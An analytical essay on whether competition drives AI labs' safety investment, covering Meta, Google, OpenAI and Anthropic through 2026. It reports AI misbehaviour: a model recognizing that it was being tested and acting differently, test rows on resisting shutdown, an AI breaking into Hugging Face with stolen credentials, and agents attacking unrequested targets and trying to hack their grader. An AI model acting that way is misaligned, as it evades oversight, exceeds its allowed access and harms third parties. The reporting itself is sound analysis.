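This sorting continued after 2021. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, joined Anthropic in 2024. When a safety researcher makes this move, OpenAI's safety staff shrinks by one and Anthropic's grows by one, even if neither company changes its budget. Researchers therefore shouldn't treat a fall at OpenAI and a rise at Anthropic as two separate pieces of evidence.

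The founders' views are a fairly convincing explanation, but if those views can outweigh competitive position for years, position can't be a very strong influence on safety investment. A weaker form of the own-lead version could still be true, in which each company has a usual level of safety work and does somewhat more or less as its lead changes.

A second reply is that safety helped Anthropic compete. A smaller company needs some way to stand out, and Lazzaro (2024) reported that growing distrust of OpenAI might be helping Anthropic attract researchers. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Anthropic moved ahead in large part because it focused early on business customers, who have good reason to want a model that behaves predictably. A safer product could then be more competitive, as in Tsoy's model.

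This reply accounts for Anthropic's behaviour only if trailing can lead a company to invest more in safety, which contradicts part of the claim. It also fits work on rare disasters less well, because that work attracts researchers more than customers. And if Anthropic had known that safety brought in a lot of business, it would have had every reason to tell investors, but it told them that the returns were unclear.

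The third reply is that, whatever its rivals were doing, OpenAI might well have treated Sutskever's team badly after he tried to remove its chief executive. In November 2023, the board fired Sam Altman. Sutskever, then a board member, supported the firing. Altman returned within days, and three board members who focused on AGI safety lost their seats. Six months later Sutskever left, and OpenAI dissolved the team he had co-led.

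Kokotajlo partly supports this explanation. He told Goldman that the removal of the board members "sealed the deal" and that people focused on AGI safety had become increasingly marginal. But he also said his concerns about OpenAI's culture began before the firing. If OpenAI was already refusing the Superalignment team's requests for chips before the firing, the conflict can't explain those refusals. It also can't explain why Anthropic's founders left three years earlier.

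The conflict was also partly about how OpenAI released its products. Lazzaro reports that Helen Toner, one of the three board members, later said Altman hadn't told the board about ChatGPT before its launch and had given it misleading information about the company's safety standards. Even if the leadership conflict is to blame, competition may also have contributed, since the two sides may have been fighting partly over commercial pressure.

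## Meta's responsible-AI reorganizations

Meta has never led Epoch's index, so its record can only show what a company does while it is behind. Between 2022 and 2025, Meta closed, split up or shrank several groups whose job was to spot harm. The first closure came before ChatGPT, and the groups mostly did a different kind of safety work from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which weakens the case that Meta gave up safety to catch up.

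### Everyday harms and catastrophes

Meta's teams dealt mostly with everyday harms, not the danger of losing control of advanced AI. Taylor (2022) reports in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* that Margaret Stewart, a vice president, set up the Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to look for ways the company's products might damage society. PC Gamer reported that the team advised Facebook Dating not to include a race filter, for example.

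The Responsible AI team worked more directly on algorithms. In a post on its approach to responsible AI, Facebook (2021) listed privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency among the hard questions AI raises. Other employees reviewed planned changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks to privacy or to children.

A company can cut responsible-AI work such as fairness while maintaining or even expanding its testing for biological weapons risks. The Responsible AI team fits the definition of safety investment fairly well. Responsible Innovation and the product reviewers fit it only partly, because many of the features they examined had little to do with the models Meta was building.

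### Two changes before ChatGPT

On 2 June 2022, Meta broke up its central AI organization and moved most of it into the product groups. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, argued in the announcement that a central organization had made it hard to build AI deeply into products (Meta, 2022). The Responsible AI team joined the Social Impact group. Jerome Pesenti, who had run the central organization and helped design its replacement, left the company.

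Bosworth was talking about AI in general, but Meta later used much the same argument for its safety staff. The argument predates the chatbot race. Axios' *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts* (2022) compared the change to how Google and Microsoft had tried to spread AI through their businesses, and *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* traces similar moves at both companies back to 2018.

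In September 2022, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had disbanded its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people. Meta said it would give most of them other roles but couldn't guarantee everyone a job. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*, the company said it still supported the team's goals but preferred teams for specific issues to one general team.

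OpenAI released ChatGPT almost three months later, so Meta can't have closed the team to catch up with it. Saving money is a better explanation. In July, Meta had reported its first fall in revenue since it went public, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told investors and staff to expect smaller teams. By September, Taylor notes, the shares had lost more than half their value that year. Competition from TikTok may have contributed to those troubles, but the two companies were competing for users and advertising, not to build the best AI model.

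### The end of the Responsible AI team

Meta's Responsible AI team shrank before the company split it up. The team started in 2020 with 30 people, grew to nearly 40, and had fallen to an estimated 25 by October 2023, according to Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, a summary of Business Insider's reporting.

After the move to Social Impact, the team concentrated more on legal compliance, which one insider described as making sure "we don't break any laws or get sued again". Pesenti thought the change was reasonable but said not everyone welcomed it. The team also published more than 20 "system cards", which at Meta were explanations of how Facebook and Instagram recommend content, not safety reports on new models.

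On 18 November 2023, Meta confirmed that it was dispersing its Responsible AI team. Most members would go to the generative AI group and some to AI infrastructure, where they would keep working on preventing harm (Kaur, 2023, *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team to other groups*). Meta said it wanted them closer to the development of its core products.

Meta was trying to catch up by then. It had formed the generative AI group in February 2023, and *Where Is Meta's Generative Play?* described the company as on the defensive after ChatGPT's release. Llama 2, released in July, was popular with developers, but OpenAI still had the strongest model and the best-known chatbot. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the split came as Meta moved more resources to generative AI.

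This step fits a racing explanation much better than the 2022 closure does. But 25 people would hardly speed up a company of Meta's size, so Meta probably didn't do it for the extra labor. It may have wanted fewer objections from a separate team, or believed, as it said, that the staff would be more useful working alongside the engineers.

### Embedding and cost cutting

There is a good case for putting safety staff in product teams, where they can hear about problems while the product is still easy to change. Engineers may also take advice more seriously from a colleague than from a distant department. Kashyap Kompella, an analyst quoted in TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*, saw some logic in the move and advises his clients to involve ethics staff during development. But he also thinks companies need separate oversight for risk and legal questions,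 which Meta's explanation does not cover.

Embedding explains where the remaining staff went, but not why the team had lost more than a third of its members before the split. Meta had laid off some of those members earlier in 2023, which Zuckerberg had called the company's "year of efficiency".

Other companies made similar cuts around the same time. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) reports that Twitter cut its ethical AI team in November 2022, days before mass layoffs under its new owner, Elon Musk. Microsoft eliminated its AI ethics and society team while laying off about 10,000 people, and Amazon laid off a similar unit at Twitch, its streaming service. Google disputed a report that it had made such cuts.

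These companies were in very different competitive positions. Microsoft had privileged access to OpenAI's models and was probably better placed than Meta in early 2023, while Twitter was barely competing in AI. If safety cuts depended on competitive position, Microsoft should have had less reason to make them. A shortage of money across the industry explains the pattern better, especially for the cuts that came before ChatGPT.

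But a company can cut jobs both to save money and to move faster. In a leaked recording, Microsoft executives told the ethics team that their own superiors wanted OpenAI's technology in products as quickly as possible. A company that has to choose which jobs to cut may start with the people who slow down its launches.

Regulation could also have mattered. Michael Bennett, of Northeastern University, suggested to TechTarget that Meta expected compliance with new AI laws to become more urgent than advice from its own ethicists. That would fit the team's earlier turn towards compliance, and would mean that some of the lost safety work had become legal work.

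### Faster reviews in 2025

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 to a poor reception. On 27 May it split its AI staff into a products team and a group called AGI Foundations, which took over the Llama models. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reported that the aim was to release products faster and that Meta cut no jobs. The reorganization is good evidence that Meta felt pressure from its rivals, but it didn't cut safety work.

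The change to Meta's product reviews was more relevant. Four days later, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, based on internal documents, that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Under the old process, human assessors had to approve a feature before a product team could release it to billions of users. Under the new one, the team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements that the team then checks for itself that it has met. A person reviews the project only in some cases, for example if it involves new risks or the team asks for more feedback.

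Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, would keep human experts for "novel and complex issues", and was auditing the automated decisions. But the internal documents show that it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content, which are not all low-risk subjects.

In 2023, Meta moved specialists into product teams. The new system went further in 2025 by letting product teams make many decisions without a specialist. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. In his experience, some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

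Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, described the plan for this change to staff in March, before Llama 4 came out, so the timing doesn't support blaming Llama 4. Allyn and Bond name competition from TikTok, Snap and OpenAI as one cause, so the pressure came at least partly from social media companies. They also connect the change to politics. Meta had recently ended its fact-checking program and loosened its rules on hate speech, while Zuckerberg was seeking favor with President Trump.

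According to an internal announcement, Meta planned to keep decisions and oversight for EU users with its Irish headquarters, which must follow stricter European laws. Meta faces many of the same rivals in Europe as in America, so competition can't easily explain why it planned to treat Europe differently. The difference suggests that the law can limit how far a company cuts its reviews even when its competitors stay the same, although Meta didn't promise in the announcement that people would carry out every European review.

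### The job cuts of October 2025

On 22 October 2025, Meta told staff that it was cutting about 600 jobs in Meta Superintelligence Labs, the AI division formed in June after Llama 4's failure. Alexandr Wang, who ran the division, wrote that a smaller team would need "fewer conversations" to make a decision, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). The cuts affected Meta's long-standing research laboratory, FAIR, and product and infrastructure teams, but not TBD Lab, which had many of the expensive new recruits. AP's *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025) reported that the division was still hiring.

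Most of the affected units did research or built products, so the 600 jobs can't all be counted as safety jobs. If Meta cut safety staff in the same proportion as everyone else, safety's share of the division stayed the same.

Meta's cuts to its risk organization in the same week are more relevant. Protti told employees that standard, automated processes now did much of the work, so "we don't need as many roles in some areas". Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* reports more than 100 cuts and says it was unclear whether they were part of the 600. The affected teams seem to have been those responsible for complying with Meta's 2019 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator.

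Automation could have improved reviews. If every review takes the same amount of time and software handles 90% of them, the same staff can spend ten times as long on each of the others. Meta gave up some of that benefit by cutting staff. The remaining reviewers could still have had more time per difficult case than before, depending on how much work the software removed.

Financial pressure was no longer a convincing reason for cutting staff by this point, since Meta's revenue had nearly doubled from $85.9 billion in 2020 to $164.5 billion in 2024. Radical Compliance offers a more ordinary explanation, that Meta hired too many people in the early 2020s and later improved its processes enough to need fewer. That could be true of the privacy staff, but Meta said its goal in the AI division was speed, and it was well behind its main rivals at the time.

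### Did Meta's leaders take extreme risks seriously?

Another possible explanation for all these changes is that Meta's leaders didn't believe in the more extreme dangers of AI. Doubts like those of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief scientist, might help explain why the company had no well-known counterpart to OpenAI's Superalignment team.

Doubts about AI catastrophe don't explain the cuts very well. A person who thinks that AI won't escape human control can still worry about biased algorithms and leaked private data, and many critics of extreme-risk arguments want companies to spend more on those problems. If these doubts affected the Responsible AI team at all, they should have protected it.

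In September 2026, by contrast, Zuckerberg wrote that users would abandon AI systems that didn't act as they intended, and that laboratories neglecting alignment would fall behind, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). On this view, competition makes companies invest in safety, much as it can in Tsoy's model. But Zuckerberg was arguing at the time that companies have enough incentive to be careful on their own, so his comments aren't neutral evidence of how Meta made its earlier decisions.

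### Safety work on the Muse models

Meta's work on catastrophic risk became much more visible in 2026. When Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April, it also published a stricter version of its safety framework, with a new section on loss of control, and introduced a series of safety reports. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta promised that the reports would cover test results, the reasons for each release and remaining weaknesses.

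The first one, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, is more than 150 pages long. It lists two teams as authors, one for preparedness, red teaming and alignment, and another for AI security. So Meta now had a specialist group for catastrophic risks, although it was inside the division that builds the models. Before adding safeguards, the group judged that Muse Spark probably reached Meta's "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons. It then added refusals and monitoring, and judged the remaining risk acceptable.

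The report includes some unflattering results. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark showed signs of recognizing that it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta found that this had affected the model's behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities. Persistent automated attackers also got past Muse Spark's safeguards more often than those of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

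Three months later, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) claimed large improvements:

| Test (lower scores are safer) | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic misalignment, such as resisting being shut down | 47.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 52.6 |
| Jailbreaks that succeed | 25.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 51.0 |
| Attacks that succeed through instructions hidden in what an agent reads | 11.9 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 3.3 |

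Meta chose and ran these tests, and a better score doesn't measure how much work went into achieving it. Meta also had a commercial reason for the improvement. In April, Muse Spark was available only in Meta's own assistant, which couldn't yet use the tools that many of the agent attacks depend on. In July, Meta began selling access to outside developers, who would connect the model to their own tools. Meta needed a model that could resist those attacks to compete for their business.

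Meta's reporting hasn't improved as steadily. It announced its first safety report on the day Muse Spark came out, but the published version is dated 20 days later, so it was either late or a revision. The report on Muse Spark 1.1 is dated the day of that model's release. In October 2026, Meta released Muse Wonder with a model card and said a full report would be available "soon", according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026).

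Meta was still behind when it expanded its catastrophic-risk work. In one set of hacking exercises, for example, Muse Spark solved 65% of the problems, compared with 93% for Claude Opus 4.6. If followers always neglected safety, Meta should have kept this work small until it caught up. But the expansion fits the own-lead version, because Meta had become much more competitive since Llama 4.

However, several other things changed at the same time. Meta had new leaders, and its models had become capable enough to reach the "high risk" threshold in its own framework, which requires safeguards regardless of the company's competitive position. Meta had also let the public download Llama, but it didn't do so with Muse Spark. Someone who downloads a model can remove many of its protections, while a company that keeps the model on its own servers can monitor users and block requests, so safeguards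 were more useful for Muse Spark than they would have been for Llama 4.

Meta's total spending was growing so quickly that safety's share of it may not have risen. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Meta planned to spend between $125 billion and $145 billion in 2026, more than double the previous year and much of it on AI.

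## What companies did when a rival's release surprised them

Meta's finances, leaders and legal duties all changed while it was reorganizing its safety teams, so the effect of competition is hard to isolate. The effect of a rival's sudden release is easier to study, because if a company changes its safety practices within weeks of the release, slower causes are less likely to be responsible. Economists call such a release a natural experiment if it changes competition for reasons unrelated to the company's own safety choices.

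ChatGPT's release alarmed Google in November 2022, and the releases of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025 alarmed OpenAI. Each time, there were signs that the threatened company wanted to release its products sooner. But a company can do that by moving engineers from other projects, without dropping any safety tests, so faster releases alone don't show that competition reduces safety investment.

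### Google after ChatGPT

By late 2022, Google had done much of the research behind modern chatbots but hadn't put one in its consumer products. Employees said the company had been wary of the technology's power and the ethical problems it would bring, according to Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). The article reprints a Bloomberg investigation that drew on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. One of them said even Google's engineers struggled to access its most advanced models.

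OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November. In December, Google's leaders declared a "code red", an internal emergency, and decided that the public might forgive flawed products if Google called them experiments. That month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles that it might have to compromise to speed up releases. Google scored products on several kinds of readiness before launch. She said that child safety would still need a score of 100%, but that 80% or 85% instead of 99% might be enough for fairness.

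Gennai's remark is unusually good evidence for the entrant version of the claim, because she proposed a lower standard within about a month of ChatGPT's launch and gave the pace of releases as her reason. But her proposal concerned fairness, and unfairness is an everyday harm, very different from biological weapons. A suggestion in a meeting also doesn't prove that Google launched anything with a score of 80%.

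The forum post *Google will recalibrate the risk of releasing AI* quotes a January 2023 New York Times report on a presentation of Google's plans. Google had started a fast-track review called the "Green Lane" and was pushing the employees who check AI for fairness and ethics to approve products more quickly. It would also look for ways for the teams building AI to review their own work, and would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take. This last plan was to accept more risk, whereas a faster review can be as thorough as a slow one. The same presentation listed more than 20 new products for that year, according to Slashdot's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (2023).

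Google's chatbot, Bard, was the first big test of the new approach. Shortly before its launch, an employee found that Bard's advice on how to land a plane would regularly end in a crash. Another employee asked Google not to launch it, in a message that nearly 7,000 people viewed. In March, according to people familiar with the matter, Gennai overruled a risk evaluation by members of her team, who had said that Bard wasn't ready and could cause harm. Google opened Bard to the public soon afterwards as an "experiment".

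Gennai said the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams working on it. Some employees thought the checks had been sufficient and Bard was safer than competing chatbots. If Gennai's account is right, Google did carry out the review, and its leaders knew about the risks when they accepted them.

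### How much of the change did ChatGPT cause?

Some of Google's problems predated its rival's release. It had pushed out the two leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, in December 2020 and February 2021, after a dispute over research. Google then promised to double its AI ethics staff, but a former employee said that managers routinely discouraged work on fairness because it got in the way of "real work". Two employees said in 2023 that ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary for most products, although they were required for research papers and some sensitive subjects.

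Google's responsible-AI team lost at least three people in January 2023, including its head of governance and programs, when Google and its parent company cut about 12,000 jobs. Whether the team lost more than its share can't be determined without knowing its size. Microsoft made similar cuts around that time, although it was OpenAI's partner, so Google's cuts are weak evidence of how it responded to its new rival. The faster reviews and the lower fairness standard are better evidence because Google introduced or proposed them to release products sooner.

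OpenAI is a useful comparison because ChatGPT had improved its competitive position. While Google was loosening its reviews, OpenAI held GPT-4 back until March and let its testers continue testing. The claim predicts this, but OpenAI had started recruiting those testers before anyone knew how popular ChatGPT would be.

ChatGPT's release isn't a perfect natural experiment, however, because Google's own caution had helped give OpenAI its opening. Product staff who wondered why Google had been slow to release AI often blamed its public commitment to ethics. ChatGPT also showed that millions of people would happily use a chatbot that made mistakes. Google's managers could have concluded that they had been too careful, and relaxed their standards partly for that reason and partly out of fear of OpenAI. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager who had worked on Google's chatbots, saw "some positive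 changes" in the code red.

### When Google caught up

If Google became less careful because it had fallen behind, it should have become more careful once it caught up. Demis Hassabis took charge of Google's merged AI laboratories in 2023. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that by December of that year, Google's Gemini model matched ChatGPT on a series of benchmarks.

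Gemini then embarrassed Google twice in 2024. It produced pictures of black Vikings and black Nazis, and later that spring it recommended glue as a pizza topping. Kahn and colleagues explain that the pictures came from an attempt to make toxic images less likely. Google had done safety work on the image generator, but had done it badly or hadn't tested the result enough, so the pictures weren't a case of neglected safety.

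It isn't clear whether the merged laboratory had more safety staff than the two it replaced. Olson's 2026 headcount has no separate figure for Google DeepMind, and a single estimate couldn't show a change anyway. Google's safety documents are easier to track than its safety staffing.

On 25 March 2025, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and took the lead on Epoch's index. The model also narrowly topped Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people choose between two anonymous answers. It scored 1437 points, against 1406 for OpenAI's latest GPT-4o, according to *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*. Under the usual formula for such scores, people would prefer Gemini's answer to GPT-4o's about 54% of the time.

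Google published no system card with the model. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, called this an apparent violation of promises that Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* adds that Google didn't use the word "safety" once in its announcement, and contrasts the missing card with the practice of Anthropic, OpenAI "and even Meta". (OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card a few weeks later.)

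Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. OpenAI retook the lead with o3 that same day, so Google had no card for its best model the whole time it was ahead. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported that one AI governance expert called the card "meager". Google promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon", and a technical report once the Gemini 2.5 models were generally available.

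Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing the finished model, but the public had been using an experimental version since March. Calling that version experimental didn't make it safer to use. Google's leaders had relied on the same label for Bard when they were trying to catch up with rivals, and the company kept using it after catching up. Even so, Google may have run the safety tests and been slow to write them up.

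Google was more careful with Deep Think, a reasoning mode it announced that May. Google wrote in its *Gemini 2.5* post that it was taking extra time for safety evaluations and expert advice "because we're defining the frontier". It seems to have been referring to Deep Think's capabilities, which could justify more testing whether or not a rival was close behind. Although the quote sounds like a developer taking more care because it was ahead of its rivals, o3 was by then ahead on Epoch's index.

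Google doesn't seem to have returned to the caution it had before ChatGPT, even after it regained ground. Its competitors never fell far behind again, though, so this is weak evidence of what Google would do with a comfortable lead. Companies may also find it harder to bring back a slow review than to drop one.

### OpenAI after DeepSeek-R1

Of the companies here, DeepSeek best fits the definition of an entrant, because few people outside the field had heard of it before R1. In late January 2025, Sam Altman called R1 impressive for its price and said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor". He also wrote, "we will pull up some releases", as quoted in BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*.

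The Hill wrote that Altman seemed less worried about DeepSeek than some others in the industry. The reaction inside OpenAI was stronger, since Kahn and colleagues report that one of the company's earlier code reds was about DeepSeek.

By the end of February, OpenAI had released o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. Its reporting had already worsened in December, a month before R1, so R1 may not explain the missing test result for o3-mini or the late system card for deep research, though both suggest the company was in a hurry.

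We also don't know which releases Altman brought forward. BGR guessed that he meant o3, which OpenAI had unveiled before R1 came out. But OpenAI didn't release o3 until 16 April, eleven weeks after his post, and only after another change of plans. His post is evidence that a new rival made him want to move faster. To show that DeepSeek made OpenAI less careful, we would need to know when OpenAI had originally planned to launch its February products and what tests it had planned for them.

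Comparing companies doesn't reveal much about R1's effect either. METR had about the same amount of time to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that February, but R1 was a cheap alternative to both companies' models, so it could have affected both equally or neither.

### OpenAI's code red over Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 and added it to Search the same day. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman declared a code red on 1 December. ChatGPT still had more than four times as many website visits as Gemini that month, but its traffic was falling while Gemini's grew. Unlike Google, OpenAI was also unprofitable and needed to keep raising money.

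*Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT* (Jacobs) summarizes the memo, which The Wall Street Journal saw. OpenAI would delay advertising, a personal assistant called Pulse, and AI agents for shopping and health. It would also hold a daily call for those in charge of improving ChatGPT and encourage people to move temporarily to the ChatGPT team. None of the delayed projects Jacobs lists was a safety project.

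Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had declared a code red several times, each time to make staff drop lower-priority tasks and concentrate on one goal, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). The effect on safety depends on which tasks count as lower priority, and the published accounts of the memo mostly name commercial products. Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* cites a later Journal report that Altman had also told teams to pause work on AGI. If they did, the code red may have temporarily slowed some of the company's most ambitious research.

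OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo. The Verge's sources said OpenAI had moved the launch up from later in the month to 9 December, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert*. OpenAI's executives denied that the model was a response to Gemini 3. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told reporters that the model had been in development for "many months" and that the code red had helped but wasn't the reason for releasing it that week.

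These accounts conflict less than they seem to. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) points out that selected customers had been testing GPT-5.2 for several weeks, so OpenAI must have finished it before the code red. OpenAI could still have moved the launch date. But if the original date was also in December, as The Verge's sources said, the launch moved by 20 days at most. That is far less than the difference between GPT-4's six months of testing and the days that some testers had with o3.

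Some employees reportedly argued that GPT-5.2 needed more time and were overruled, according to *When Speed Beats Perfection* (Garner, 2025), a commentary for project managers. The evidence is thin, and the employees may have wanted the time for safety tests or just for a better product. The staff who complained about GPT-4o the year before said which tests they thought OpenAI had rushed.

OpenAI's safety documentation was better than it had been after DeepSeek's release. On the day GPT-5.2 launched, OpenAI published a system card, *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which described the model's safeguards as "largely the same" as those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The card reported tests of jailbreaks, deception and health advice, among other things. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, a long review of the model, found no major safety concerns, although one of its sections is titled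 "Rush Job".

A system card published on time doesn't show how long testers had, and GPT-5.2 probably needed less new testing because it came only a month after GPT-5.1. Even so, the DeepSeek and Gemini 3 episodes show that the same company can document its releases patchily under one competitive threat and fully under the next.

A fair comparison would need a company that Gemini 3 barely threatened, and by then there was hardly one left. Anthropic was perhaps the closest, with 40% of the business market against OpenAI's 27% and Google's 21%, according to Menlo Ventures figures that Kahn and colleagues cite. OpenAI disputes the figures and notes that Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. But Google was gaining business customers too, so Anthropic also had a reason to hurry. It would be more useful to compare OpenAI's own releases, by checking whether outside testers had less time with GPT-5.2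 than the two weeks METR had with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a month earlier.

Competition may have had more effect on the kind of model OpenAI was trying to build. According to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, a hostile summary of the Journal's reporting, Altman wanted OpenAI to top leaderboards like LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and to make "better use of user signals". People tend to reward answers that please them, so training a model on their reactions can make it sycophantic, meaning that it flatters users and agrees with them even when they are wrong or unwell.

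OpenAI had strong reasons to avoid that outcome. It already faced several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to suicides, and on the day GPT-5.2 came out, a new suit linked the chatbot to a murder-suicide in Connecticut. Simo said the new model was better on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. If she is right, OpenAI worked on some of the harms that engagement can cause while also trying to make ChatGPT more engaging. Counting safety staff or measuring the length of a testing window would not show which effort influenced the model more.

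## Delayed and restricted models in 2026

Google and OpenAI tried to release products sooner after rivals surprised them with ChatGPT, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3. In 2026, however, leading companies several times held back models, stopped training runs and moved engineers to safety work. These decisions are better evidence than a written policy because the companies had to give something up. If companies invest more in safety when they are ahead, the delays should have come mainly from those with a comfortable lead.

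| Date | Company | What it did | Cost | Stated reason | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–June | Anthropic | Held back Claude Mythos | Much of a lead of several months, by its own account | Cybersecurity risks | Ahead, by its own account |
| August | OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold | About 20% more computing power on monitored work | Stricter safety standards | About level with Anthropic |
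| From 7 August | OpenAI | Moved GPT-6 Astra to more secure environments | 59% fewer chips for Astra-class models within a week | Signs of critical hacking ability | About level with Anthropic |
| September | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A competitive disadvantage, by its own account | Safety and security work | Slightly ahead of Anthropic |
| By mid-September | Meta | Delayed a Muse model | A later launch | Safety and security concerns | Third |
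| 28 September | OpenAI | Halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Up to seven weeks | Unauthorized behavior | Slightly ahead of Anthropic |
| November–January | Anthropic | Postponed training its next model | At least six weeks | Security and alignment | One of the top two |

### Anthropic holds back Mythos

Anthropic's delay of Claude Mythos is the clearest case of a company giving up part of its lead for safety. In October, Dario Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June. He thought this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

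The main worry was hacking. In June, Amodei called the preview version perhaps the best symbol of AI's power and risks, because it showed that frontier models could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. When Anthropic widened access that month, it offered Mythos 5 only to cybersecurity organizations and government partners. It gave the public Claude Fable 5, which passes certain requests to a less capable model, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic CEO Amodei calls for binding AI safety rules amid IPO push*.

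This is what the own-lead version predicts, and it resembles Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022. Epoch didn't score the early version of Mythos Preview, so OpenAI appeared to be leading during months when Anthropic believed it was ahead.

However, Amodei is the only source for the size of that lead, and he described it shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The abilities that put Mythos ahead of other models may also have made it dangerous to release, and a company with no lead might also have held back a similarly dangerous model.

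Anthropic didn't choose every restriction on its models in 2026. In June the White House used export controls to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon told officials about a jailbreak. Amodei had tried to explain to officials why he saw no need to shut the model down. In *AI #173*, thezvi considered the jailbreak trivial because older models could easily find the same weaknesses in code. The shutdown doesn't count as safety investment by Anthropic, but it showed other developers that the government could take a leading model off the market.

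### OpenAI stops training

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists this among several such incidents in 2026. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them.

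OpenAI said on 18 August that it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful results, for two weeks on models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also moving resources towards safety. Thezvi quotes Altman telling Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" and that OpenAI had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring.

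Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored work needs. A job that used 100 chips now needs about 120, so about a sixth of its computing power goes to monitoring. This share isn't directly comparable with the 6% of research computing power that Anthropic reported using for safety in July, because OpenAI's figure covers only monitored work and Anthropic's covers all of its research.

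OpenAI's chip allocations also show that pausing a model is different from investing in safety. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities and moved the model to more secure environments. Over the next week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

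These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analyzed, and that total chip use in those workloads fell by only about 2%. OpenAI slowed one group of models and mostly used the chips for others. Some of that work may have been safety research, but some may have made the other models more capable.

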